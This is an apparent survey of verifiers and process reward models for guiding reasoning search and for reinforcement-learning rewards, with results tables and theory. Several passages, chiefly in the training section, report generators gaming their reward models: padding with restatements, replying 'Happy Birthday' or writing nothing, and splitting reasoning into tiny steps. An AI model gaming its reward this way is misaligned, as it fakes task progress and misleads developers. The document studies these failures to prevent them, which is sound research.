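If the generator will read the feedback, the explanation of each defect matters too, but most benchmarks don't measure it. *Reasoning Jury* tested the effect of explanations using 1,920 solutions to AIME 2026 problems. The jury flagged defects in 877 solutions, and the same generator then tried again on those. Its new attempts were correct 71.2% of the time when it received only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when it also received a description of each defect and its severity.

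## Steering generation with an imperfect verifier

A search can use a verifier's scores for prefixes to abandon weak candidates, keep the best of several continuations, copy prefixes in proportion to their scores, or erase steps and try again. CER's search over coding-agent runs and BetaPRM's adaptive computation combine several of these moves. These methods all use the verifier many times within one solution, so its mistakes matter more than when it chooses once among finished answers.

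### Dropping weak candidates early

A guided search normally scores each candidate after it finishes its next step. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each candidate after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step. With 16 candidates, for example, a process reward model scores the 16 partial steps, the generator completes the best four, and each of those branches into four new candidates.

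Judging a step by its opening works only if the early score predicts the score of the full step. Their correlation was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. The researchers compare this with a simple model in which the score is a sum of independent contributions from the step's L tokens. In that model, the correlation after τ tokens is √(τ/L), so reaching 0.8 requires generating 64% of the step's tokens. These correlations don't measure whether the scores are accurate. If the scorer overrates a complete step, it will usually overrate the opening too.

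The table shows accuracy with 64 candidates on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, and on MATH-500. The percentages in brackets are the computation used, relative to scoring full steps.

| Generator and scorer | Problems | Full steps | Cut at 64 tokens | Cut at 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, *Math-Shepherd* | SAT | 43.1% | 42.8% (62%) | 40.6% (57%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | SAT | 45.6% | 44.6% (50%) | 39.5% (41%) |
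| Llama-3.2-3B, *Math-Shepherd* | MATH-500 | 51.4% | 51.2% (91%) | 51.3% (69%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *Math-Shepherd* | SAT | 51.4% | 53.5% (53%) | 56.8% (42%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Skywork | SAT | 51.0% | 53.9% (48%) | 55.1% (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *Math-Shepherd* | MATH-500 | 58.8% | 59.3% (49%) | 66.1% (36%) |

Cheshmi and colleagues report a 1.4- to 9-fold saving in computation with no loss of performance. That holds for Qwen in most settings, but Llama lost accuracy in every setting, and lost more with fewer candidates. With four candidates on the SAT questions and the *Math-Shepherd* scorer, cutting at 64 tokens used 18% of the computation but lowered Llama's accuracy from 37.1% to 32.6%. The researchers think Qwen gained because it writes long, exploratory steps, so early cuts make room for other ideas. But both versions of the search keep the same number of candidates, so it is still unclear why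 judging less text would improve the choices.

### Beam search over steps

Beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes after each step, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the score measures. In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.9% on five reasoning benchmarks with a single attempt and no verifier. Beam search lowered the average to 46.0% when it ranked prefixes by step correctness, but raised it to 58.7% when it ranked them by estimated probability of success.

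On one of their problems, the search ranked by step correctness produced correct steps that brought the solution no closer. The problem defines a sequence by x_1 = a and x_(n+1) = 2x_n + 1, and asks for the largest k for which the first k numbers 2^(x_n) − 1 can all be prime. The search wrote out further terms of the sequence, as far as x_21, and the scorer gave these steps 0.999 or 1.000 because each was correct.

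The best way to use a fixed amount of computation on a problem also depends on the problem's difficulty. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted the MATH-500 problems into five levels by how often a PaLM 2 model solved them, then chose the best method for each level. Easier problems tended to benefit from revising a first answer, while harder ones needed independent attempts or a search guided by a process reward model. Choosing by difficulty beat best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation when the model revised its answers, and nearly did so with guided search for some amounts of computation.

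However, measuring difficulty took 2,048 attempts per problem, and Snell and colleagues left that computation out of the comparison. On the hardest problems, extra computation hardly helped, and using a larger model worked better. On easier ones, the small model with extra computation could beat a model about 14 times its size. They also found that a scorer trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected that GPT-4's solutions in that dataset differed too much from PaLM 2's, and trained their scorer on rollouts instead.

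Later studies confirm that no single method is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best choice depends on the generator, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared well-known strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that none was best in every case.

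### Tree search

A tree search can return to a prefix that beam search would have discarded for good. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models by having GPT-4 propose steps and judge its own partial solutions. In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. After each equation, GPT-4 rated the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search kept the best five partial solutions.

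This method solved 74% of 100 hard games, compared with 4% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary reasoning reached 49% when a game counted as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. About 60% of ordinary attempts had already failed after the first equation. For crosswords, the researchers used depth-first search, which follows the most promising line and backs up one step when the evaluator rates that line as hopeless.

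The Game of 24 suits search unusually well because it has only three steps and the remaining numbers often make a dead end obvious. Newer models also do much of this searching within a single reasoning trace. In 2026 tests by Bhat and colleagues, Qwen3-30B solved 95% of these puzzles with ordinary reasoning.

Monte Carlo tree search picks a promising prefix, adds a step, completes the solution, and passes the finished solution's score back to every prefix on the path. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares it with simpler methods on 23 sets of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and the matching Qwen scorer.

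Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but both searches generated many more tokens than best-of-8. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at the first finished solution, reached only 46.0%. At least one of eight ordinary attempts was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the generator produced some correct answers that the scorer did not select.

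The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that decline is unavoidable in any forecast, but the weaker early scores still put tree search at a disadvantage, because best-of-N can rely on the late scores alone. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one scorer, which was trained mainly to judge whether steps were correct. Setlur and colleagues used a score that included progress and got better results from beam search than from best-of-N.

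### Why a wider search can hurt

A search that considers more candidates is more likely to include a good one, but also more likely to include a bad one that scores well by luck. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) model this in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* with n candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the scorer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each candidate's true quality.

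The right candidate's score is correct on average, because it is a single draw. The highest score among the wrong candidates is too high on average, by about

σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

where log is the natural logarithm. Once this bias exceeds Δ, the best wrong candidate has the higher expected score. Setting the two equal gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is 2.65 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, so three are too many. It rises to about 16 when Δ/σ is 2.33 and about 91 when it is 3. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search. In the experiments, a beam search of width k kept k prefixes and sampled k next steps for each, so a pool of 16 candidates corresponds to a width of 4.

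Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They scored the text either by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that generated it, or with *Math-Shepherd*'s process reward model.

| Generator | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
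| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Perplexity never helped meaningfully, and it lowered accuracy for two of the three models. The process reward model helped all three, and the best results came at the greatest width tested. Dalal and colleagues did not test greater widths because a run at width 4 on one subject took about a week on one processor.

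The experiment shows that a better scorer supports a wider search, but it does not test the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, so they could not calculate either scorer's limit in advance. They also did not search widely enough to reach the point where the process reward model would begin to do harm.

Two of the model's assumptions also make the limit too strict, and Dalal and colleagues present it as a lower bound. The model assumes only one right candidate however large the pool is, but a generator that is often right produces more right candidates as the pool grows, and those can also score high by chance. The simple formula also overstates the bias in small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.33σ, while the true average is 1.74σ.

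Passing the limit also does not make a search worse than a single attempt. With Δ/σ = 1 and a pool of 16, the right candidate gets the top score about 26% of the time, while a random pick from the same pool is right 6% of the time. Under these assumptions, noise alone can never make the top-scoring candidate a worse choice than a random one. The losses for Llama and Mistral therefore suggest that perplexity systematically favoured wrong steps, perhaps because dull or repetitive text is easy to predict.

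Widening a search guided by a process reward model can reduce accuracy. In tests by Fadeeva and colleagues on sets of 100 problems, beam search ranked by step correctness began to lose accuracy at a width of about 5 on OlympiadBench and 3 on science questions. It remained competitive on MATH, which resembles the reward model's training data.

Dalal and colleagues suggest that developers check for this problem with a small test, comparing search widths 1 and 2 on a few problems with known answers and looking at the gap between the two highest scores at each choice. In one biology test using perplexity, that gap was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 choices. At one of these choices, the search picked a wrong path that scored −3.0405 over the right one, which scored −3.0496.

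### Resampling and the ideal distribution

When only the top-scoring prefixes are kept, a tiny difference in score can decide which ones survive. Resampling instead chooses prefixes at random, favoring those with better scores. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Feng and colleagues applied to mathematics in 2024, uses resampling. In the version that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, the generator adds one step to each of N prefixes, and each prefix then gets a weight equal to its new estimated success probability divided by its old one. The method then draws N prefixes according to these weights, so some appear more than once and others are dropped.

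For example, suppose one prefix's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a second's stays at 0.5, and two others' fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The weights, and the average numbers of copies, are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first prefix gains a copy on average because its estimate rose, even though it is still below the second's. A prefix that the verifier underrates is less likely to survive but still has a chance.

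Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define what such a method should ideally produce. Let π be the generator's own distribution and let τ be a weight for each finished text y, given the problem x. The ideal guided distribution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × τ(x, y)

If τ is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for others, π* contains only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator's output. For a graded reward r, τ can be exp(r/β), where a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

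The true value V of a prefix is the average of τ over the generator's completions. With τ equal to 0 or 1, V is the success probability. If V were known exactly, a generator could sample from π* with the rule that Yang and Klein used in *FUDGE*, choosing each step with probability proportional to

π(step | prefix) × V(prefix + step)

In practice, V comes from a trained scorer and contains errors.

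### Small errors over a long text

Rohatgi and colleagues use a generator that writes random strings of a, b and c to show how these errors build up. A string is valid if it contains no c. About one in 10^70 random strings of 400 letters is valid. With exact values, the generator never writes c and chooses a and b equally often, so a string contains 200 a's on average.

Suppose the scorer overestimates V by 10% whenever the latest letter is a. The generator then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, and the average number of a's rises to about 210. In ideal strings this count has a standard deviation of 10, so the distribution has moved by nearly one standard deviation. At 40,000 letters, the average is about 20,950 instead of 20,000, while the standard deviation is only 100. The guided and ideal distributions would then hardly overlap, although no score was off by more than 10%. In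 general, the distance from the ideal distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where ε is the relative error and H the length, until it approaches its maximum.

All these strings are still valid, so this error changes which valid strings appear but not how many are valid. In a second example, the error lowers quality. The generator writes strings of 0s and 1s, and the reward is the share of 1s. With suitable settings, the ideal guided generator writes 1s 73% of the time. Suppose the scorer is always one step late, so its score for a prefix doesn't reflect the latest digit. Its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they are the same for both possible next digits, so the generator writes 1s only half the time, the same as without guidance.

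### A random walk that can erase steps

A late score can still show that the previous step was a mistake, provided the generator can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, allows this. It adapts a method that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 for sampling in theoretical computer science. At each round it does the following:

1. With probability 1/2, it leaves the text unchanged. This helps the process to settle into a stable distribution.
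2. Otherwise, it gives the option of erasing the latest step a weight equal to the scorer's value for the current prefix.
3. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the scorer's value for the extended prefix.
4. It picks one of these moves with probability proportional to the weights.

After a fixed number of rounds, VGB returns the text if it is finished, and otherwise runs again.

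The table shows the moves for the three-letter example, with the same 10% bias, when the text changes. The prefix is somewhere in the middle of the string.

| Latest letter | Erase it | Add a | Add b | Add c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0% |
| b | 49% | 27% | 24% | 0% |

The bias makes the algorithm more likely both to add an a and to erase it. These effects cancel exactly in the long run, so finished strings contain as many a's as b's on average.

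Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works in general under two conditions. A program must be able to compute τ exactly for finished texts, and the scorer's value for every prefix must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then comes as close to π* as desired after a number of rounds proportional to H² × (1 + ε)^4, apart from logarithmic factors. A run may end with an unfinished text, so the total computation grows roughly as H³, or H² with a known refinement. This is far faster than generating whole texts until one passes by chance, but much slower than writing the text once, since H² is 160,000 for a 400-letter string.

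The second condition is demanding because it rules out even one large mistake. If a scorer gives 0.9 to a prefix whose true success probability is 0.1, then 1 + ε is at least 9 and the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of 6,561. A weaker theorem requires only a limit on average errors, without an exact final check. But its bound grows as H^5, and it guarantees only that most typical ideal outputs keep a reasonable probability of appearing.

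The experiments used a simpler version of VGB that stops at the first finished text. With a trained scorer on the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than the step-by-step rule did, and the gap grew with length. VGB also found valid strings in less time on a task designed to produce late scores.

The other tests used small language models. In one, a model completed sequences of brackets from unfamiliar openings, and VGB achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety than the standard methods with a similar number of calls to the generator. In another, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python code. VGB matched the ideal distribution of lengths more closely but did no better on the types of object or the number of distinct tests.

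The same model also wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The score recorded only whether an "e" had appeared yet, and was multiplied by a factor that controlled how often VGB erased. Over a wide range of settings, a language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from the usual method, which only blocks forbidden tokens. Most of these gains required extra computation, and none of the tests involved long mathematical reasoning.

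### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues' method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC), also makes random choices but never erases a step. It combines the probability V_t that the latest step is correct with the estimated success probability q_t after that step, and proceeds as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. VGSC accepts it with probability w = (V_t × q_t)^α, where α sets the strength of the guidance.
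3. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five in total.
4. If it rejects all five, it falls back on choosing one of them, with probability proportional to w/(1 − w).
5. It produces five separate traces in this way, and their answers go to a majority vote.

Suppose one proposal restates the problem, with V_t = 0.99 and q_t = 0.50, and another makes progress, with V_t = 0.90 and q_t = 0.80. With α = 1, VGSC accepts the first with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.72. With α = 10, these probabilities fall to 0.0009 and 0.037. The second proposal is then about 42 times as likely to be accepted as the first, but VGSC will usually reject both.

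With α = 10, the fallback chose 67% of steps on average, ranging from 20% on MATH to 83% on common-sense questions. This matters because, if the scores are exact, accepted steps follow the intended distribution exactly, but fallback steps still only approximate it. VGSC also samples step by step, and Rohatgi and colleagues showed that errors accumulate in this kind of sampler. That is less of a concern here because the solutions averaged only 3 to 10 steps.

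The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator with verifiers based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer. Accuracy is the average over mathematics, science, common sense and logic benchmarks. Computation is in trillions of operations per problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
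| Beam search, step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search, success probability | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search, success probability, then vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 57.5% | 15,045 | 288 |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 61.9% | 13,839 | 265 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

With nearly equal computation, VGSC with α = 5 beat the weighted vote by 2.5 points. Some of that lead depends on how the weighted vote combines step scores, since weighting each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product raised the result to 61.1%. The plain vote used about a sixth as much computation, and the researchers did not test one large enough to match VGSC's computation. The computation figures also assume that the two verifiers share most of their layers' work, but in the actual program they did not.

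Most of VGSC's advantage over beam search seems to come from random selection and voting, not from combining two scores. Beam search with both scores reached 53.6%, or 60.8% with a final vote. VGSC with α = 10 reached 61.8% using only step correctness and 62.4% using only success probability, both close to the full method's 63.1%. On 100 OlympiadBench problems, VGSC (α = 5) produced at least one correct trace out of five for 52% of problems, compared with 43% for beam search by step correctness. The beam-search traces were also much more similar to each other.

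The gains varied with the generator. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, VGSC reached 63.3%, compared with 61.1% for the best beam search, but generated more than twice as many tokens. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, VGSC (70.4%) was level with the weighted vote (70.2%). With the original Qwen generator and the lightweight ReProbe verifier, VGSC reached 56.2%, compared with 55.5% for a plain vote of 25, and used about a quarter fewer tokens.

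VGSC also fails when the verifier consistently prefers wrong reasoning. One science question is whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it comes between them alphabetically. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, so VGSC and the weighted vote both gave the answer no, while a plain vote gave the correct answer.

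## Training the generator on intermediate rewards

When a verifier's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, they change the generator's parameters, and the generator can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. A verifier used only to guide a search affects just the current solution.

### How a step gets credit

Each training update makes the tokens of an attempt more or less likely. The direction and size of the change depend on a token's advantage, which measures how much better things went than a baseline. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, give the general form, which without discounting is

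A_t = (r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T) − b

Here r_t is the reward for step t, T is the last step and b is the baseline, often the average reward of other attempts at the same problem. A step gets credit for every reward from that point on, because it may have influenced all of them.

In outcome-only training, every reward before the end is zero, so all steps have the same advantage. Process rewards give each step its own value, r_t. The usual arrangement attaches this reward to the step's last token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

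Suppose a generator attempts the earlier remainder problem eight times and gets it right twice, so the baseline for the final-answer reward is 0.25. In one attempt, it makes its mistake at step 4. The step scores are invented and run from −1 to 1, and the last column leaves out the baseline.

| Step | Step score | Credit from the final answer | Credit from summed step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the task | 0.9 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
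| 2. Finds that 3^6 leaves a remainder of 1 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| 3. Notes that remainders repeat every six powers | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| 4. Writes 100 = 6 × 16 + 2 (wrong) | −0.8 | −0.25 | −1.1 |
| 5. Concludes that the remainder is 2 (wrong) | −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.3 |

The final-answer reward penalises all five steps equally. The process reward penalises the faulty division most and rewards the first two steps, though it also penalises the correct third step because of what followed.

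Some algorithms are meant to assign credit to individual parts of a response using only rewards for final answers. PPO, for example, usually trains a second network to predict the outcome from each prefix and uses that prediction as the baseline. In Cui and colleagues' tests, adding such a network did not improve the generator.

### Why summing step scores fails

Summing the scores rewards length. If the generator restates the task five more times and gets 0.9 for each restatement, the total for its wrong solution rises from 1.5 to 6.0. A correct five-step solution with 0.9 for every step would get 4.5.

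*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in real training. In one example, a solution opened with three steps of preliminary thinking, which the scorer rated highly, and then made mistakes in the calculation. Summing the scores made the preliminary steps more likely and the calculation less likely, so the generator learned to write preliminary steps and never solve the problem.

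Their remedy is to judge a solution by its worst step, as many developers already do when they choose among finished solutions. If w is the worst of n steps, the return for step t, which replaces the sum in the advantage, is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the remainder example, steps 1 to 4 each get −0.8 and step 5 gets 0. Extra restatements no longer help, because the minimum stays at −0.8. But the rule gives the three correct steps the same penalty as the error, so within a single attempt it loses much of the detail that step scores provide. Only attempts in which the correct steps lead to something better can offset their penalty.

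In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that needs no other change to the training code. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

Here T is a constant, not the last step. When T is 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments, nearly all the weight in the remainder example falls on step 4.

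### Results of taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 generators on about 8,000 competition problems. Training collapsed at step 25 when the reward was based on the sum of the scores. By step 80, the larger mathematics model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. Training was stable for more than 200 steps when the reward was based on the lowest score instead. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests for each type of reward.

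| Generator | Before training | Final answers | Step scores | Step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in roughly 30% of the training steps. Combining the two worked best, but its 5-point lead over final answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one test with 40 problems. Without that test, the lead is 0.6 points for that model and more than 3 points for each of the other two generators. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model, which favors methods whose accuracy later falls.

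When step scores were the only reward, accuracy fell sharply from about training step 270 while the scores rose, and the same happened in every experiment of this kind. The generator had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. A scorer that reads from left to right cannot detect that no solution will follow, so it does not penalize such a reply. Gadetsky and colleagues' third generator exploited the same weakness. Checking final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this failure.

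Two other failures came from details of the training setup. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline once for every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The generator learned to put everything into one very long step. In another version, they doubled the weight of the step scores, and at training step 361 some long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. Training collapsed within five updates. The scorer failed to penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

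### Why DeepSeek rejected process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known case against process rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised this to 86.7%. The traces grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward either directly.

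DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
3. A trained scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole process.

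DeepSeek found models that score reasoning steps useful for ranking finished responses and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show that the approach can't work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that step rewards might prevent a model from learning to correct itself. It offers no evidence, but the risk is plausible with scorers that treat everything after an error as wrong.

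The third reason has the most support. Pan, Liang and Lin explain that as a generator trains, its text becomes less like the scorer's training data, so the scorer has to extrapolate. Longer training therefore gives the generator more opportunities to exploit the scorer's errors. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, while Cheng and colleagues' generators trained for at most 1,000 and still exploited the scorer when it was the only source of reward.

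DeepSeek's discussion of the failed attempt includes no measurements, such as the scorer's accuracy or the generator's results with and without it, so outsiders can't tell whether a better scorer would have changed the outcome. The attempt is also hard to compare with the experiments that favour process rewards, because those mostly use models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which may need more help. DeepSeek's own early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek succeeded only with larger ones.

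### Updating the scorer during training

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, tackles the problem of an outdated scorer by retraining it continually. It uses the implicit rewards described earlier, which need only final answers as labels. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes four responses to each problem, and a program checks the answers or runs the code. PRIME drops problems that the generator finds too easy or too hard.
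2. The reward model scores every token of the remaining responses.
3. PRIME updates the reward model to better predict which responses were correct.
4. It combines the token scores with the result of the answer check and updates the generator.

The generator, the reward model and its fixed reference all start as copies of the same model. The reward model therefore scores every token zero at first, and training begins with final-answer rewards alone.

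Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming tests. After 240 steps, it reached 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with final-answer rewards alone. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same reward on the training problems. Although each step took 28% longer according to the paper's timings, training was about twice as fast overall. PRIME kept a lead of 3.7% when the researchers extended training to 800 steps. It also improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO.

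Updating the reward model was essential. A frozen reward model started accurate but became steadily worse at telling right responses from wrong ones, while updated models improved. A reward model first trained on 500,000 extra responses, mostly by other models, did worse than one that started as a plain copy of the generator.

PRIME adds up its token scores, yet its training did not collapse. This may be because its reward model is trained so that a response's total score predicts whether the answer is correct. If padding made wrong solutions score well, the reward model's next update would lower their totals.

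PRIME still checks every final answer, so it does not show that step scores can replace those checks. Its gains are also weak evidence that the generator learned from accurate step scores, because implicit rewards locate errors poorly. Gao and colleagues cite work suggesting that implicit rewards rely on superficial features of the text and generalise worse than rewards from an ordinary scoring layer.

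### Rewarding the correct part of a failed attempt

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the scorer for a narrower purpose. Their method, VPPO, ignores the size of the step scores and uses them only to find the first error in a failed attempt. It then rewards the steps before that error. Before subtracting the group's average, it gives each token

- 1 if the attempt reached the correct answer,
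- α if the attempt failed but the token belongs to the rewarded prefix,
- 0 otherwise.

The researchers set α to 0.5. If the group's average is 0.35, the first three steps of the remainder example get +0.15 and the last two get −0.35. When all attempts at a problem fail, GRPO gives the generator nothing to learn from, but VPPO still favours the correct openings. VPPO applies the scorer only to failures, so a solution gets full credit even if it makes a mistake and then fixes it, or reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

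In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step, and correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. To test whether such openings were useful, Liu and colleagues took AIME 2025 questions that a model had failed in all 32 attempts and generated 32 continuations from each correct opening. The continuations solved eight more of the 30 questions. But with up to 32 openings per question, the second round could include more than 1,000 attempts per question, and the reported comparison doesn't show how many questions the same number of fresh attempts would have solved.

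The generator learned to exploit this reward too. When VPPO rewarded the whole correct opening, the generator split its reasoning into many small steps, which put more of the text before the first error. Liu and colleagues stopped this by withholding the reward from the end of the opening, for as many tokens as the prompt contains.

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. The mixed method adds the average step score to the final-answer reward.

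| Generator | Before training | GRPO | Mixed | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO beats GRPO by a modest 1.4 to 1.9 points, and each training step takes about 1.1 times as long. Simply mixing in the step scores did worse than ignoring them. VPPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the generator solved at least once in 128 attempts, by 2.5 to 6.6 points. This suggests that VPPO preserved approaches that final-answer rewards would have suppressed.

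VPPO designs its reward around finding the first error, because developers already train and test scorers to do this. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) instead proposes training and judging scorers by their effect on the generator.

### When final answers are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt. They assume a fixed set of n recorded attempts, each H steps long, and a total reward that is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner picks the step rewards that best fit the recorded totals. When it uses them to estimate how well a new policy (a way of choosing steps) will do, the error is at most proportional to

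H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

|R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded attempts did.

The data needed therefore grows with H³ and C. Methods that see every step reward also need data in proportion to C, so outcome supervision increases the requirement by at most a factor that depends on a power of H. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information in final answers. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) puts the increase for fixed datasets at one factor of H. Ignoring constants, a 20-step problem would need 20 times as much data as it would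 with step rewards.

The result is surprising because one step's estimated reward could be too high and another's too low by the same amount, so that the errors cancel. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same states. If the errors before and after a shared state varied much, some attempts would combine errors that did not cancel, and their estimated totals would fit badly.

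In text, however, the state is the entire prefix, and long attempts rarely share one, so C can be enormous. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 50 tokens, C is at least 2^50, or about 10^15. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that either kind of supervision will work with a realistic amount of data.

It also does not cover a learner that has to discover good solutions for itself. For that case, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the number of reward parameters grows.

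Liu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths. If the tree is H steps deep, training takes at least about 2^H/H attempts with final-answer rewards, but about H with rewards for correct prefixes. Similarly, someone guessing a combination of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities to try with feedback only on the whole combination, but needs at most 20 guesses with feedback on each digit. A real scorer sometimes flags the wrong step, which would shrink the advantage. These results suggest that final-answer rewards are enough when the generator already succeeds fairly often, and that step rewards help most when it almost never does.

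Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that progress is a safe reward to add up, but success probability is not. In a written solution, the progress of all the steps adds up to

(q_1 − q_0) + (q_2 − q_1) + … + (q_T − q_(T−1)) = q_T − q_0

At the end, q_T is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q_0 is fixed by the problem. The policy that maximizes this reward therefore also gets the most correct answers. This holds whichever model's progress the developers measure, which supports Setlur and colleagues' use of a second model. If the reward is q itself, a generator in a promising position can collect it again each time it repeats itself. The proof assumes that the values of q are accurate, but a trained scorer can still reward useless steps by mistake.

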